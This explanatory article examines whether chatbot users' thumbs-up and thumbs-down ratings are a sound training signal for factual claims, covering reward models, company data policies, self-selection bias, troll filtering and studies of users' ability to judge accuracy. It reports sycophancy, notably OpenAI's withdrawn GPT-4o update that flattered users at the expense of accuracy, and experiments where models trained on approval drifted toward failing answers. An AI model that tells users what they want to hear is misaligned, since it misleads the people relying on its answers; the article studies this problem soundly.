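# Thumbs-up ratings from chatbot users as a training signal for factual claims

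## What a thumbs rating is and how it differs from a paid rater's judgment

A thumbs rating is an optional thumbs-up or thumbs-down that a user gives to an answer in a chat product such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The companies that run these products use the ratings to find faults and compare versions of a model, and some also train models on them. The ratings then serve as a preference signal, meaning any data about which answers people like, used to train or select a model.

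ChatGPT had thumbs buttons when OpenAI launched it in 2022, and through December of that year OpenAI also ran a feedback competition whose winners got $500 in credits. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes how, before the launch, OpenAI had let only developers and researchers use its language models, and the people who judged answers were mostly a limited group of raters working before release. Anyone with a web browser could use ChatGPT, so the rater pool, meaning the people whose judgments make up a preference signal, could now include any user who clicked a button.

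### Where a rating enters training

Developers train a chatbot's model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. It gains a great deal of knowledge, but it continues documents and does not consistently answer questions. Later stages teach it to answer them, and OpenAI described two in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company first trains the model to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, and the training system scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

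OpenAI combines several reward signals and gives each a weight. These include whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the Model Spec (its public description of how its models should behave), and "do users like them". When a correct answer is unpopular, the weights determine which quality the model learns to favour.

People cannot score every response a model writes during training, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's ratings. Its scores then guide the chatbot's training. Usually, a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the reward model learns to predict that choice. A thumbs rating applies to a single response, with no second one for comparison. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, inferred from OpenAI's account that the company had trained a reward model directly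 on thumbs ratings, and called this unusual but feasible.

The lack of a second answer matters a good deal for factual questions, because a user who sees only a false answer may have no reason to suspect it. A paid rater who sees an accurate answer next to the false one at least learns that there is a disagreement to settle.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a model against three reward models at once. The first predicted which response paid annotators would find more helpful. The second penalised unsafe responses, also based on annotators' choices. The third predicted whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would put a heart emoji on the response. They fixed the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for the heart signal. Users give hearts in the same way as thumbs-ups, voluntarily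 and to one answer at a time. None of the three reward models had factual accuracy as its sole target, so training rewarded a true answer only as far as annotators found it more helpful or users liked it.

OpenAI took a similar step with thumbs ratings themselves in an update to its GPT-4o model. It withdrew the update in April 2025 because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or candour.

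### What the companies do with a click

Google's Gemini labels its rating buttons "Good response" and "Bad response". According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, a user can stop after clicking one or go on to select a reason, write a comment and attach files. ChatGPT had a similar system when Cooper and Zafiroglu studied it in May 2023. Clicking a button opened a text box with checkboxes for whether the answer was helpful, true or harmful. Users who asked for a second attempt could also rate it as better than the first, worse or the same, which gave OpenAI a comparison between two answers.

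The optional reasons users can give make a rating easier to interpret. A thumbs-down alone could mean that the answer was false, rude, too long, or true but unwelcome. A user who ticks a box for inaccuracy has at least specified the complaint, though they may be wrong about the facts.

A user who rates a response usually lets the company use the whole conversation. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the entire conversation attached to feedback, even if the user has opted out of training. Similarly, under Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, which covers consumer accounts, Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years, separates it from the user's ID before using it, and may use it for research, for studying user behaviour and for training models. It does not combine the feedback with the user's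 other conversations. On Anthropic's commercial products, clicking the thumbs button can also allow Anthropic to train on a customer's chats.

Gemini users can switch off Keep Activity, the setting that lets Google save their chats and use them to improve its models. If they then send feedback, Google still collects it, along with context that includes the last 24 hours of chats, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the accompanying answers to privacy questions (both updated in August 2026). Specially trained teams review the material. Google keeps it for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, and may use it to develop its machine-learning technologies.

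Meta is vaguer. The version of its *Privacy Policy* that took effect in December 2025 allows the company to use people's interactions with its AI features to develop and improve those features. The interactions include feedback, as Naidu (2025) noted in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, a summary for the Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms. According to ConductAtlas, another tracker, a newer version followed on July 23, 2026, with more detail on AI agents and personalisation. In a separate statement about training data, Meta lists "human ratings" among the labels it may attach, but doesn't specify whether users or paid staff supply them. For chats in which a business uses Meta's AI to answer its customers, Meta says directly that it may use feedback to improve the AI.

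These policies allow companies to train on ratings but do not show that they do, and they give no weights or quantities. Firmer evidence of use comes from the GPT-4o update, the Meta experiment and an older case in which user feedback was used to improve accuracy. Cooper and Zafiroglu report that OpenAI took feedback from ChatGPT users about non-factual responses, added further labelled comparisons, and trained reward models that made GPT-4 less prone to invent facts than GPT-3.5. Users can evidently help a company find errors, but in this case they were reporting that a response was untrue, which is more specific than disliking it, and OpenAI did not rely on their reports alone.

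### Paid raters and users compared

The company or its contractor chooses which paid raters to hire, and may look for expertise. Han and colleagues describe the usual raters as expert annotators. Chatbot users aren't selected this way, and decide for themselves each time whether to rate a response.

Paid raters also train on guidelines written by researchers, which can tell them to mark down a pleasant answer if it contains a false statement. According to Google, its human reviewers read a subset of Gemini chats, assess whether responses were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Users see only a thumb icon and decide for themselves what it means.

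An employer can also check a paid rater's work by giving the same answer to two raters to see whether they agree, or by slipping in a question with a known answer. Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey on ChatGPT feedback gives an idea of how much control a researcher can have over paid participants, although their respondents were filling in a questionnaire, not rating answers for a company. They recruited part of their sample through Prolific, a site that supplies paid participants, and admitted only Prolific users with at least ten earlier submissions and an approval rate of 95% or more. They also discarded responses that failed attention checks.

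Companies have no such control over users, though they can inspect the ratings afterwards, as Google's review teams do. Meta's researchers mostly left their ratings as they were. Han and colleagues noticed that users seldom reward a refusal, even a justified one, and tried to filter out the data that discouraged refusals. Filtering helped only marginally, and they ended up keeping the data, including adversarial examples, and relying on a separate safety reward model to offset the bias. That may be reasonable for safety, but it would work for factual errors only if some other part of the training rewarded accuracy strongly enough.

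Who wrote the prompt may matter more than any of this. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who worked on the reinforcement learning behind ChatGPT, called the question "important and understudied" in a remark that Lambert quotes. He thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person does the prompting and the labelling, "especially when the user does both". He gave no data in the passage, so this is an informed guess. A plausible reason is that people put their assumptions into their questions, so when they judge the reply they are also judging whether the chatbot accepted those assumptions, while a stranger reading the same exchange has less to lose if it did not.

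The difference between users and paid raters is not absolute here. Some of the prompts Meta used to train for helpfulness came from annotators, and a company could easily ask its raters to write a question and then judge the replies. Schulman's worry would apply to those raters too, though less strongly. A company could also have a paid stranger with no attachment to a user's question judge the replies to it.

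Finally, paid raters and users may or may not look things up before rating an answer. An employer can forbid searching, allow it, or require it and pay for the time, though a paid rater on a tight quota may skip a required search. Users can also search, but nobody asks them to, and many will have gone to the chatbot to avoid searching.

Paid raters are not better judges in general. Han and colleagues come close to arguing that users are better, because annotators apply preferences that researchers have defined for them, while real users have goals and contexts that no guideline captures. Users know more than raters about whether a letter struck the right tone for their sister, or whether a meal plan suits their family. This advantage is much less obvious when the answer makes a claim about the world that the user has no special way of knowing.

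### Confirming and correcting answers

A factual claim is a statement that is true or false regardless of how anyone feels about it, and that evidence can in principle settle. One example is "Humans use only 10% of their brains." Many people believe it, but it is false, since brain scans show activity in practically every region over the course of a day.

Suppose a user who believes that people use only 10% of their brains asks a chatbot how to unlock the other 90%. A reply that offers exercises for activating the supposedly idle regions is a confirming answer, meaning one that agrees with what the user already believes about a fact. A reply explaining that the brain has no idle regions is a correcting answer, meaning an accurate one that contradicts the user's false belief.

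Now suppose a second user, who has read that the 10% figure is a myth, asks whether that is true and gets the same explanation. The answer that corrected the first user is a confirming answer for the second, and a good one. Confirming answers can be true or false. Many users are right about many things, and an accurate chatbot will often agree with them, so a high approval rate for confirming answers would not by itself prove anything wrong with the ratings. The problem arises when users approve of answers that confirm false beliefs.

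A company may not be able to tell why a user gave a correct explanation a thumbs-down. Some users reveal a false belief in their question, but others don't, and then the rating looks the same whether the user rejected the facts or found the tone condescending. If enough people who believe a myth give its correction a thumbs-down, a reward model trained on their ratings can learn to score the correction low. If they are glad to have learned something and give it a thumbs-up, the model can learn to score it high.

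The question here is whether users rating answers about matters of fact favour those that confirm their beliefs over those that correct them, and whether a model trained on these ratings comes to repeat the errors its users share. Sycophancy is a broader problem. The behaviour that led OpenAI to withdraw its update included flattery, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, all of which a chatbot can do without getting any facts wrong.

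## Who gives ratings, and how self-selection distorts them

### How few answers get a rating

Most answers never get a rating. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) measured how often programmers at Google clicked the thumbs buttons that appear on every response from an assistant called Cider Chat. The researchers drew 372 people at random from those who had made more than ten requests in nine weeks. These people sent about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 of the replies, or 0.6%. Only 2% of their conversations contained a rating. The researchers attribute this to a lack of motivation, since rating an answer means interrupting one's work.

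Rates were higher for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022 as a research project. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed about 227,000 conversations from its first three and a half months in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. About 31% of users gave at least one rating and 19% of conversations contained one, but users rated only about 4% of the bot's messages. All three figures describe the same data, so a published "feedback rate" is hard to interpret without knowing whether the company counted users, conversations or messages. On Meta's later and much larger Meta AI, users put a heart on about 0.1% of responses.

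Users choose which answers to rate, so the rated answers are not a random sample. If they were, a low rate would do little harm, since pollsters survey far less than 0.6% of a population. The BlenderBot data give an idea of how users choose, because Xu and colleagues also paid crowdworkers to judge thousands of the bot's messages, both rated and unrated.

The crowdworkers called 83% of the bot's messages good, but only about half of users' thumbs ratings were thumbs-up. Xu and colleagues' figures imply that users rated about 3% of the messages the crowdworkers considered good and 7% of those they considered bad, so users were about twice as likely to rate a bad message.

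The ratings did carry information. Crowdworkers approved of 90% of the messages that users had liked, against 82.5% of the unrated ones. They agreed much less with the dislikes. By the same calculation, they approved of about half of the messages that users had disliked, and either the users or the crowdworkers could have been right about these. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), an earlier report on the same chatbot, found that crowdworkers agreed with 70% of likes and 79% of dislikes. But that comparison counted a message as disliked if even one of three crowdworkers objected to it, which made likes harder to confirm.

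BlenderBot users who gave a thumbs-down could pick a reason, but the menu combined "Nonsensical" and "Incorrect" into a single option, so the data don't show how many users were disputing a fact.

### Which requests people approve of

Ratings also vary with the type of request. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) examined 100,000 American conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from January to September 2024, each with at least one thumbs rating. They sorted the conversations by kind of work and calculated the share of positive feedback for each kind. The 15 common activities with the highest shares included two kinds of writing and editing, four concerned with choosing or buying things, and six kinds of research into health, culture, law, policy and society. The 15 with the lowest shares included five kinds of visual design and five of data analysis.

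Users were happiest with several kinds of factual research. Copilot may have been good at it, or users may have missed more of its errors there, because a false statement about a law can look just like a true one, while a wrong picture is obvious at once. The study did not check the answers for accuracy, so it is unclear from the ratings which explanation is right.

Tomlinson and colleagues warned of potentially strong selection bias in the ratings and based most of their analysis on a separate random sample of conversations, in which a language model judged whether Copilot had completed the user's task. Activities with high completion rates in that sample also tended to have high positive feedback, with a correlation above 0.75. Selection therefore does not seem to have changed the ranking of activities much. This is some reassurance for a company using ratings to decide whether to work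 on images or prose, but much less for one using them to decide which of two answers to a medical question is true.

These results describe Copilot, and may not carry over to ChatGPT, where people do more writing, as Tomlinson and colleagues note.

### Who clicks, and what the buttons let them express

Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, aiming mainly to recruit people who had given feedback. Of these, 76% had used the thumbs buttons, 63% had compared a regenerated answer with the original, and 29% had written a comment. More than three quarters were under 35, and 63% were men. Two fifths had used AI or data science tools seriously before ChatGPT, and a fifth worked or had worked in the field.

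Daily users were more likely than others to give thumbs ratings, but the association was weak. The researchers caution that their sample doesn't represent ChatGPT users in general or those who leave feedback, because they recruited participants through their own networks, online forums and Prolific. The participants were also early adopters, as only about 15% of American adults had tried ChatGPT at the time.

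Over half of the surveyed people who gave thumbs ratings said they did so at least every second time they used ChatGPT, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.6% of replies that were rated at Google. The survey had sought out people who rate, and people remember their habits imperfectly. The two figures also measure different things, since someone who rates one answer in a session of twenty has rated that session but only 5% of its answers.

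If heavy users rate more often, their experience will count for more. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports that more active Bing Copilot users complete more of their tasks, but the pattern did not appear in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a product like Copilot, frequent raters could be people for whom the chatbot already works well. That doesn't mean they know more facts. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, 78% of respondents felt confident that they could evaluate systems like ChatGPT, but nobody tested whether they could.

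Many people don't rate answers because they don't know they can. This was the most common reason among 78 respondents who had used none of ChatGPT's feedback features, given by about a third of them. Other products make the buttons harder to find. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), working with the online marketplace eBay, inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features. Eight had no way to give feedback on those features. In others, users had to hover over an answer or press and hold it before the buttons appeared.

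The design can also change the ratio of praise to complaints. Frik and colleagues found that products almost always asked for negative feedback, but asked for positive feedback much less often or in less detail. Some accepted both on their websites but only complaints in their mobile apps. Two companies with equally good chatbots could therefore report quite different positivity rates because they placed their feedback buttons differently.

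Users may also disagree about what they are rating. When Frik and colleagues tested a prototype with 13 eBay users, some thought the thumbs rated the text on the screen, and others thought they rated the whole feature. Some of those who had to report a serious problem, such as a harmful answer, first looked for another way to do it, in several cases because they thought the thumbs were only for voting. A company that relies on thumbs-downs to find its worst answers may therefore miss some of the users who want to report them.

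Cooper and Zafiroglu's broader criticism is that ChatGPT's design encourages quick, frequent, individual judgments about performance. Users cannot discuss an answer with one another before rating it. At the time of the study, they also could not change a rating afterwards, so someone who gave a false answer a thumbs-up and later learned the truth could not withdraw it. *Feedback by Design* (2026) cites earlier work that found such feedback noisy, sparse and skewed towards crude acceptance or rejection.

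### How selection can sink a correct answer

Users react to an answer and then decide whether to rate it, so the company sees only the reactions of those who do. If displeased users are more likely to leave a rating than pleased ones, the ratings will make the answer look less popular than it is.

Suppose a correct answer reaches 1,000 users, 200 of whom hold a false belief that contradicts it. Those 200 reject the answer, and 3% of them click thumbs-down. The other 800 accept it, and 0.5% of them click thumbs-up. The answer gets 6 thumbs-down and 4 thumbs-up, so 40% of its ratings are positive, though 80% of its readers accept it.

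In general, if *a* is the share of users who accept an answer, *u* the chance that one of them clicks thumbs-up, and *d* the chance that someone who rejects it clicks thumbs-down, then

positivity rate = *a* × *u* / (*a* × *u* + (1 − *a*) × *d*)

When *d* equals *u*, the positivity rate equals the share of readers who accept the answer. In the example, *d* is six times *u*, so six in seven readers, or about 86%, would have to accept the answer for the positivity rate to reach 50%.

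The click rates here are invented, but gaps of this size do occur. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system whose quality was 34% according to its ratings and 83% according to an estimate that allowed for selection. They work at Cisco, and the figures come from an earlier publication of their own correction method, so the 83% is not an independent measurement. Messages typed by Google's programmers were similarly lopsided. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the messages' tone and found that about 7% were negative and 1% positive. Part of the reason may be that people have to write again when an answer fails but can leave when it succeeds.

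The effects described so far do not favour false answers. If the same 1,000 users saw an answer confirming the popular error, and the other 800 knew it was wrong, 3% of those 800 would object, giving 24 thumbs-down against one thumbs-up from the 200 believers. The false answer's positivity rate would be 4%, far below the correct answer's 40%, because selection overrepresents displeased users, who are right in this case.

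But people often ask a chatbot about something because they don't know the answer. Suppose the 800 have no opinion beforehand and will accept whatever they read. The correct answer still gets 4 thumbs-up and 6 thumbs-down. The false one now satisfies all 1,000 users, so it gets 5 thumbs-up and no thumbs-down, a positivity rate of 100%. On these assumptions, a reward model trained on the ratings would learn to score the false answer higher, even though only a fifth of users believed it before asking.

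The distortion therefore depends on how many of the people who don't share the error know enough to object to it. Well-known myths have many informed critics, but an obscure mistake about a drug interaction or a tax rule may have hardly any. In that case, the few people who firmly believe the mistake could give nearly all of the thumbs-downs.

A company cannot tell from the ratings alone how much self-selection distorts them. The 4 thumbs-up and 6 thumbs-down could equally have come from 400 satisfied and 600 dissatisfied users who all clicked at a rate of 1%. Morandi and Viswanathan prove that, in their model, many combinations of quality and click rates fit the same feedback equally well. An analyst therefore needs outside knowledge about how readily people click.

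Companies can try to reweight the ratings to correct for selection, but this would recover only the share of users who found the answer satisfactory, which is how Morandi and Viswanathan define quality. In the example with 800 undecided users, a perfect correction would raise the true answer's rating from 40% to 80% and leave the false one's at 100%, so the false answer would still be rated higher.

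### Filtering out trolls

Some users deliberately give misleading ratings. Meta's researchers took this risk seriously when they launched BlenderBot 3, because in 2016 people had taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write offensive messages. In a companion study, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), Ju, Xu and colleagues tried to separate "helpers", who label honestly, from "trolls".

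The researchers took messages that crowdworkers had already labelled as safe or unsafe for a conversation and divided them among simulated users, about ten messages each. Helpers kept the correct labels, while trolls reversed 80% of theirs in the main test. The researchers then trained a small language model on 200 of these labelled messages to tell safe from unsafe, and tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled ones. Its error rate was 4% when all the users were helpers and 31% when half were trolls.

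To find the bad labels, the researchers split the training data into parts, trained a model on all but one, and had it predict the labels in the remaining part. They treated a label as suspect if it differed from the prediction. They could then remove the suspect messages, everything from users with too many suspect labels, or both. They also tested a troll who was harder to catch, one who submitted only subtly unsafe messages and marked them all as safe. The table gives the error rates after training.

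| What the researchers removed | Ordinary trolls | Trolls who mark subtly unsafe messages as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 21% |
| Suspect messages | 19% | 31% |
| Suspect users | 23% | 38% |
| Suspect users, then suspect messages | 12% | 28% |
| Exactly the bad labels (a theoretical best) | 8% | 5% |

Removing whole users worked less well against ordinary trolls than removing single messages, because it also discarded the honest labels that even trolls sometimes give. Combining the two worked best, because a user's record helped identify trolls and the message filter caught some of what remained. Against the subtler trolls, all three filters did more harm than good. Ju and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages, so nothing offset the wrong labels.

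A sincere user who is wrong about a fact presents a similar difficulty, although the study did not test for it. Suppose a user rates ten answers, nine of them sensibly, and gives a thumbs-down to a correct explanation that people use their whole brain. One odd rating in ten would not get this user removed as a troll. A message filter, which looks for disagreement with other raters, might catch the rating, but only if other people's ratings had trained the model to predict a thumbs-up. If the explanation had drawn 4 thumbs-up and 6 thumbs-down, the model could learn to predict a thumbs-down, and the filter would then flag the four users who had rated it correctly.

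Xu and colleagues later applied a user-level filter to real thumbs ratings. They trained a reward model on about 94,000 ratings from BlenderBot users, and it matched crowdworkers' judgments on 80.7% of test messages. Filtering out unreliable users raised this to 82.0%. A reward model trained on about 23,000 crowdworker judgments reached 88.8%, and adding the filtered user ratings raised that to 89.2%. The test favoured the model trained on crowdworker judgments, because crowdworkers had also labelled the test messages, but the gain from filtering was small in any case.

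One reason may be that trolls were less of a problem when rating messages than when chatting. Xu and colleagues classified about a quarter of BlenderBot conversations as hostile or deliberately provocative. Yet crowdworkers approved of 81% of the messages that users liked in those conversations, compared with 92% in ordinary ones, and the researchers concluded that much of the feedback was probably genuine. Most of the disagreement between users and crowdworkers must have had other causes, including honest differences of opinion, which a troll filter isn't meant to remove.

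### How the pool changes without anyone deciding it

The mix of ratings also changes as models improve, even if users' rating habits stay the same. Suppose that out of 100,000 answers, an early model produces 10,000 plain failures, such as broken code or a reply to the wrong question, and 1,000 correct answers that contradict something the user believes. If users click thumbs-down on 3% of each, the company gets 300 complaints about failures and 30 about correct answers. A better model cuts the failures to 1,000, so the company gets 30 complaints of each kind. The share of thumbs-downs given to correct answers has risen from 9% to half.

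As a model improves, thumbs-downs could become a less reliable guide to its errors from one year to the next, even if the company keeps the same training method. Crowdworkers rated 85.3% of BlenderBot 3's responses as good and 94.4% of those from its successor, BlenderBot 3x, so the share of poor responses fell by more than 60% in a single update. A more accurate model may also contradict its users more often, because it no longer repeats mistakes it used to share with them.

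A chatbot's users also change over time. Tomlinson and colleagues found that Copilot users' requests became more varied over nine months in 2024. They attribute this to a changing population of users, because another analysis found that individuals narrowed their range of tasks over the same period. Cooper and Zafiroglu expected ChatGPT's users to change in a similar way as it spread beyond early adopters, and thought the kinds of feedback might change too. Newcomers could have more false beliefs about technology, or fewer about their own trades, and no published figures show which effect is larger.

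Dissatisfied users may stop using the chatbot. At Google, programmers whose messages had been more negative in one four-week period were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next, with a correlation of only 0.15 between tone and return. If people who dislike being corrected leave, the remaining ratings will favor correct answers more. But if the company trains the model to please them and they stay, their ratings will still be used in the next round of training.

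## When a user can tell whether an answer is true

A rating can reflect an error only if the user notices the error. Users who run a program that a chatbot wrote will see if it crashes, and users who ask about their own town or trade can compare the answer with what they know. But a user who asks for the usual dose of an unfamiliar drug cannot tell whether the answer is right without looking it up.

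Whether users can check an answer depends on their expertise as well as on the subject. A pharmacist can quickly judge an answer about a dose, while a novice programmer may not notice that a program runs without errors but produces the wrong totals. Timing matters too, because some errors show up only later. A user may find advice about a tax deduction convincing in March and learn that it was false when the tax office writes in September. Few users will go back to the old chat to rate it.

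How much a company can learn about truth from users' approval depends on a single ratio: the share of true answers that users approve of, divided by the share of false answers they approve of. By Bayes' rule,

odds that an approved answer is true = odds that any answer is true × ratio

If users approve of true and false answers equally often, their approval is no evidence that an answer is true. If they approve of 60% of true answers and 20% of false ones, they are three times as likely to approve of a true answer as a false one. For a chatbot that is right half the time, three quarters of the answers they approve of will then be true.

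### Results the user sees at once

When code crashes, a thumbs-down is good evidence of a fault, though it doesn't identify the fault. A thumbs-up is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the user found the result acceptable. For example, a script that sorts a customer list may run without errors but drop everyone with an accent in their name, and the user may not notice.

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested whether a small language model could keep improving from users' reactions alone. The model attempted 30 tasks each day in WebShop, a simulated online shop where it had to find and buy products that matched a request. A simulated user, who knew whether the purchase was right, reacted to each attempt in words. Each night, the system trained the model on the attempts a judge had accepted, and Kongsilp compared several judges.

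In one version, the model learned only from attempts the user had plainly praised. It had at most seven examples in two weeks, none of them a failure. Scores in three of the five runs still rose from about 13 points out of 100 to between 54 and 61, close to the 63 reached by models trained on the true outcomes. Scores in the other two hardly changed. The models mostly learned a simple skill, completing a purchase at all, and the products they bought matched the requests no better than before.

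Results were worse when Kongsilp made the simulated user behave more like a person. In one exchange, the user wanted men's loafers, the model bought nothing, and the user thanked it warmly for trying and left. A second model, used to classify the user's reactions, counted this as a success. Three of five runs fell almost to zero after learning from one to three such exchanges on the first night. With a stricter judge that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result, four of five runs stayed between 53 and 60 for two weeks. Those four then fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although few of their examples were failures, and Kongsilp could not explain why.

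Clicking a thumbs-up is more deliberate than saying thanks, so politeness is probably a smaller problem for thumbs ratings. But users can also see at once whether a chatbot has done what they asked, and some approve just because it has. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied conversations from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than prompts picked at random, and in examples the researchers read, users praised the chatbot for not refusing improper requests.

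### Facts the user knows from experience

A user may know that the local library closed last year, or that a menu has moved in the latest version of their accounting software. A company cannot hire raters who know every town and trade, so a complaint from such a user may be the only sign it gets that an answer is out of date. The case for user feedback is strongest for facts like these, and the best evidence for it comes from written comments.

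People often correct a chatbot without being asked. For *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024), one of the researchers read 223 conversations and found 101 instances of feedback in 77 of them. Users repeated or rephrased their request in 37 instances, asked for clarification in 24, pointed out an error and explained how to fix it in 18, and gave praise in 9. In the other 13, they said only that the answer was wrong, which is the feedback most like a thumbs-down.

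*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), a later paper by the same three researchers, measures how much such comments help models correct their answers. The researchers collected 1,000 real exchanges in which a user had complained about an answer. A language model screened the complaints and kept only the half or so that would apply to anyone asking the same question. The same model and a much smaller one then each revised the criticised answers, once with the user's comment and once without it. The comments raised the share of issues fixed from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one.

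Don-Yehiya and colleagues also suggest why earlier researchers found user feedback disappointing. Developers often ask a language model to judge which of two answers is better. The researchers gave a strong model this task for cases in which only the revision written with the user's comment had fixed the issue. It chose the fixed answer in just 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. The judge tended to favour stylistic polish, and it did worst on errors that models also failed to find on their own. A company that relies on such judges could discard useful feedback because its tests don't detect the improvement.

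There is also evidence that models can learn from comments during training. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that uses the change in a model's behaviour after it reads the user's next message as a training signal. For example, if the user asks for a more direct answer, training penalises the filler in the original reply and reinforces the part that answered the question. The method, applied to WildChat conversations, improved scores on standard tests of alignment and instruction-following without harming other abilities.

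Liu and colleagues got mixed results from similar data. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, once with the complaint included and once from scratch, and trained two smaller models on the rewritten answers. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short exchanges, using the complaints raised scores in three of four comparisons and made no difference in the fourth. On WildBench, which has longer and harder questions, it lowered scores in all four, in one case from 52 to 32. The researchers suggest that a model trained to guess users' unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

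Biased judges could account for part of the disagreement, because Liu and colleagues also used models to score the answers. But we can't be sure they account for all of it, because the two studies measured different things. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether a comment helps a model repair the answer it refers to, without any training. Liu and colleagues tested whether training on repaired answers makes a model better at other people's questions. The first could be true even if the second is true only sometimes.

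Neither study measured whether the users were right. Don-Yehiya and colleagues counted an issue as fixed if the revision addressed the comment, which was also judged by a model. On the real conversations, the model's judgments agreed only modestly with a human annotator's (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If a user insisted that people use only 10% of their brains and the revision agreed, the issue could count as fixed. The screening step should have removed some such complaints, but it relied on a model to detect the user's error.

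Both studies are also about comments, which contain much more information than a thumbs rating. In a separate test, Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers, mostly about code and mathematics, and generated complaints that varied in detail. Explaining how to fix the error raised the share of repaired answers by 9 percentage points for the large model and 32 for the small one. Naming the problem without the solution added 6 and 17 points, and saying only that the answer was wrong added 3 and 10. When the planted error was a reversed cause and effect, this least detailed complaint made the large model slightly worse at repairing it. All the complaints in this test were justified, but real users sometimes give a thumbs-down without good reason.

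Liu and colleagues came closer to thumbs ratings when they trained models only on whether each reaction was positive or negative, using unpaired feedback (judgments of single answers to different prompts). Vicuna-7B stayed about the same on the short questions and got worse on the hard ones. Mistral-7B started from much lower scores and improved, though in one comparison hardly at all. The labels were poor, however. A language model had sorted users' messages into praise, complaint and neither, and on fully annotated conversations it matched the human labels only 55% of the time. Real thumbs ratings avoid this sorting error because users choose positive or negative themselves.

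Experience can also mislead. Someone who took antibiotics for a cold and felt better three days later knows that they recovered, but not whether they would have recovered without the pills. If a chatbot correctly explains that antibiotics don't work on colds, that person may give it a thumbs-down as confidently as the user who knows the library has closed. A company should therefore give more weight to users' ratings of answers about whether the library is open than of answers about what cured their cold.

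### Claims the user cannot check, or does not

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) measured how well people tell right answers from wrong ones on sight. They showed 5,151 American users of generative AI a screenshot of a chatbot giving either a correct or a wrong answer to a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Someone who knew the subject would have noticed the errors. One wrong answer recommended watering the snake plant every day and keeping it in direct sunlight, and another gave a maximum dose about three times too high.

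Participants rated the accuracy of the correct answers at 3.78 out of 5 on average, and that of the wrong ones at 3.63. Between correct and wrong answers, their overall impression of the chatbot differed by only 0.12 standard deviations, and their trust in it by 0.08. They trusted the medical answers least, but this caution about the topic did not make them noticeably better at spotting the wrong dose. Unlike users giving a thumbs-up, participants rated answers on a five-point scale and were reading somebody else's question. Still, if users' approval varies this little with the truth, the ratio is close to 1 and a company can learn hardly anything about accuracy from a single rating.

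People can check most such claims in principle. In a survey of 1,000 American users, also by Warren and colleagues, about 95% said they verified answers some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 paid participants six factual questions, such as which animal other than a primate first recognised itself in a mirror, along with a chatbot's answer that was wrong half the time. Participants could look things up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

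Some participants checked every answer and others checked none. Whether they checked depended mainly on prior attitudes, such as how much they already trusted chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with it more often if it had a warm manner. Consulting a second AI system was associated with higher accuracy, but searching the web was not. A thumbs-up therefore doesn't show the company whether the user checked the answer.

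Kongsilp tested what happens when a model trains on approval from people who cannot see the outcome. The test used τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service desk where the model changes bookings and orders in a database. A language model played the customer and saw only the conversation. In one exchange, the customer asked to cancel all their upcoming flights, the model failed to complete the task, and the customer replied that everything was perfect.

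Before any training, Kongsilp compared customers' reactions with the true outcomes in 292 conversations. On retail tasks, customers clearly approved after 50% of the successes and 6% of the failures, a ratio of about 8. On airline tasks, they clearly approved after 6% of the successes and 30% of the failures, a ratio of 0.2, so approval was evidence that the model had failed. These estimates are rough because they rest on only 34 approvals. One likely reason for the reversal is that the correct response to some airline requests was to refuse them, which gave customers little reason to approve.

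Kongsilp trained two models nightly for 30 days on conversations that customers appeared to approve of. In 80% of the conversations used for training, the model had failed but the customer had thanked it. The larger model fell from completing 23% of its test tasks to 4%. Training on approval was not the only cause, since models trained only on true successes also fell, to 13%. With three runs of each kind, the gap between 4% and 13% was not statistically significant. The difference was much clearer on airline tasks, where models trained on true successes completed 35% and those trained on approval completed 2%.

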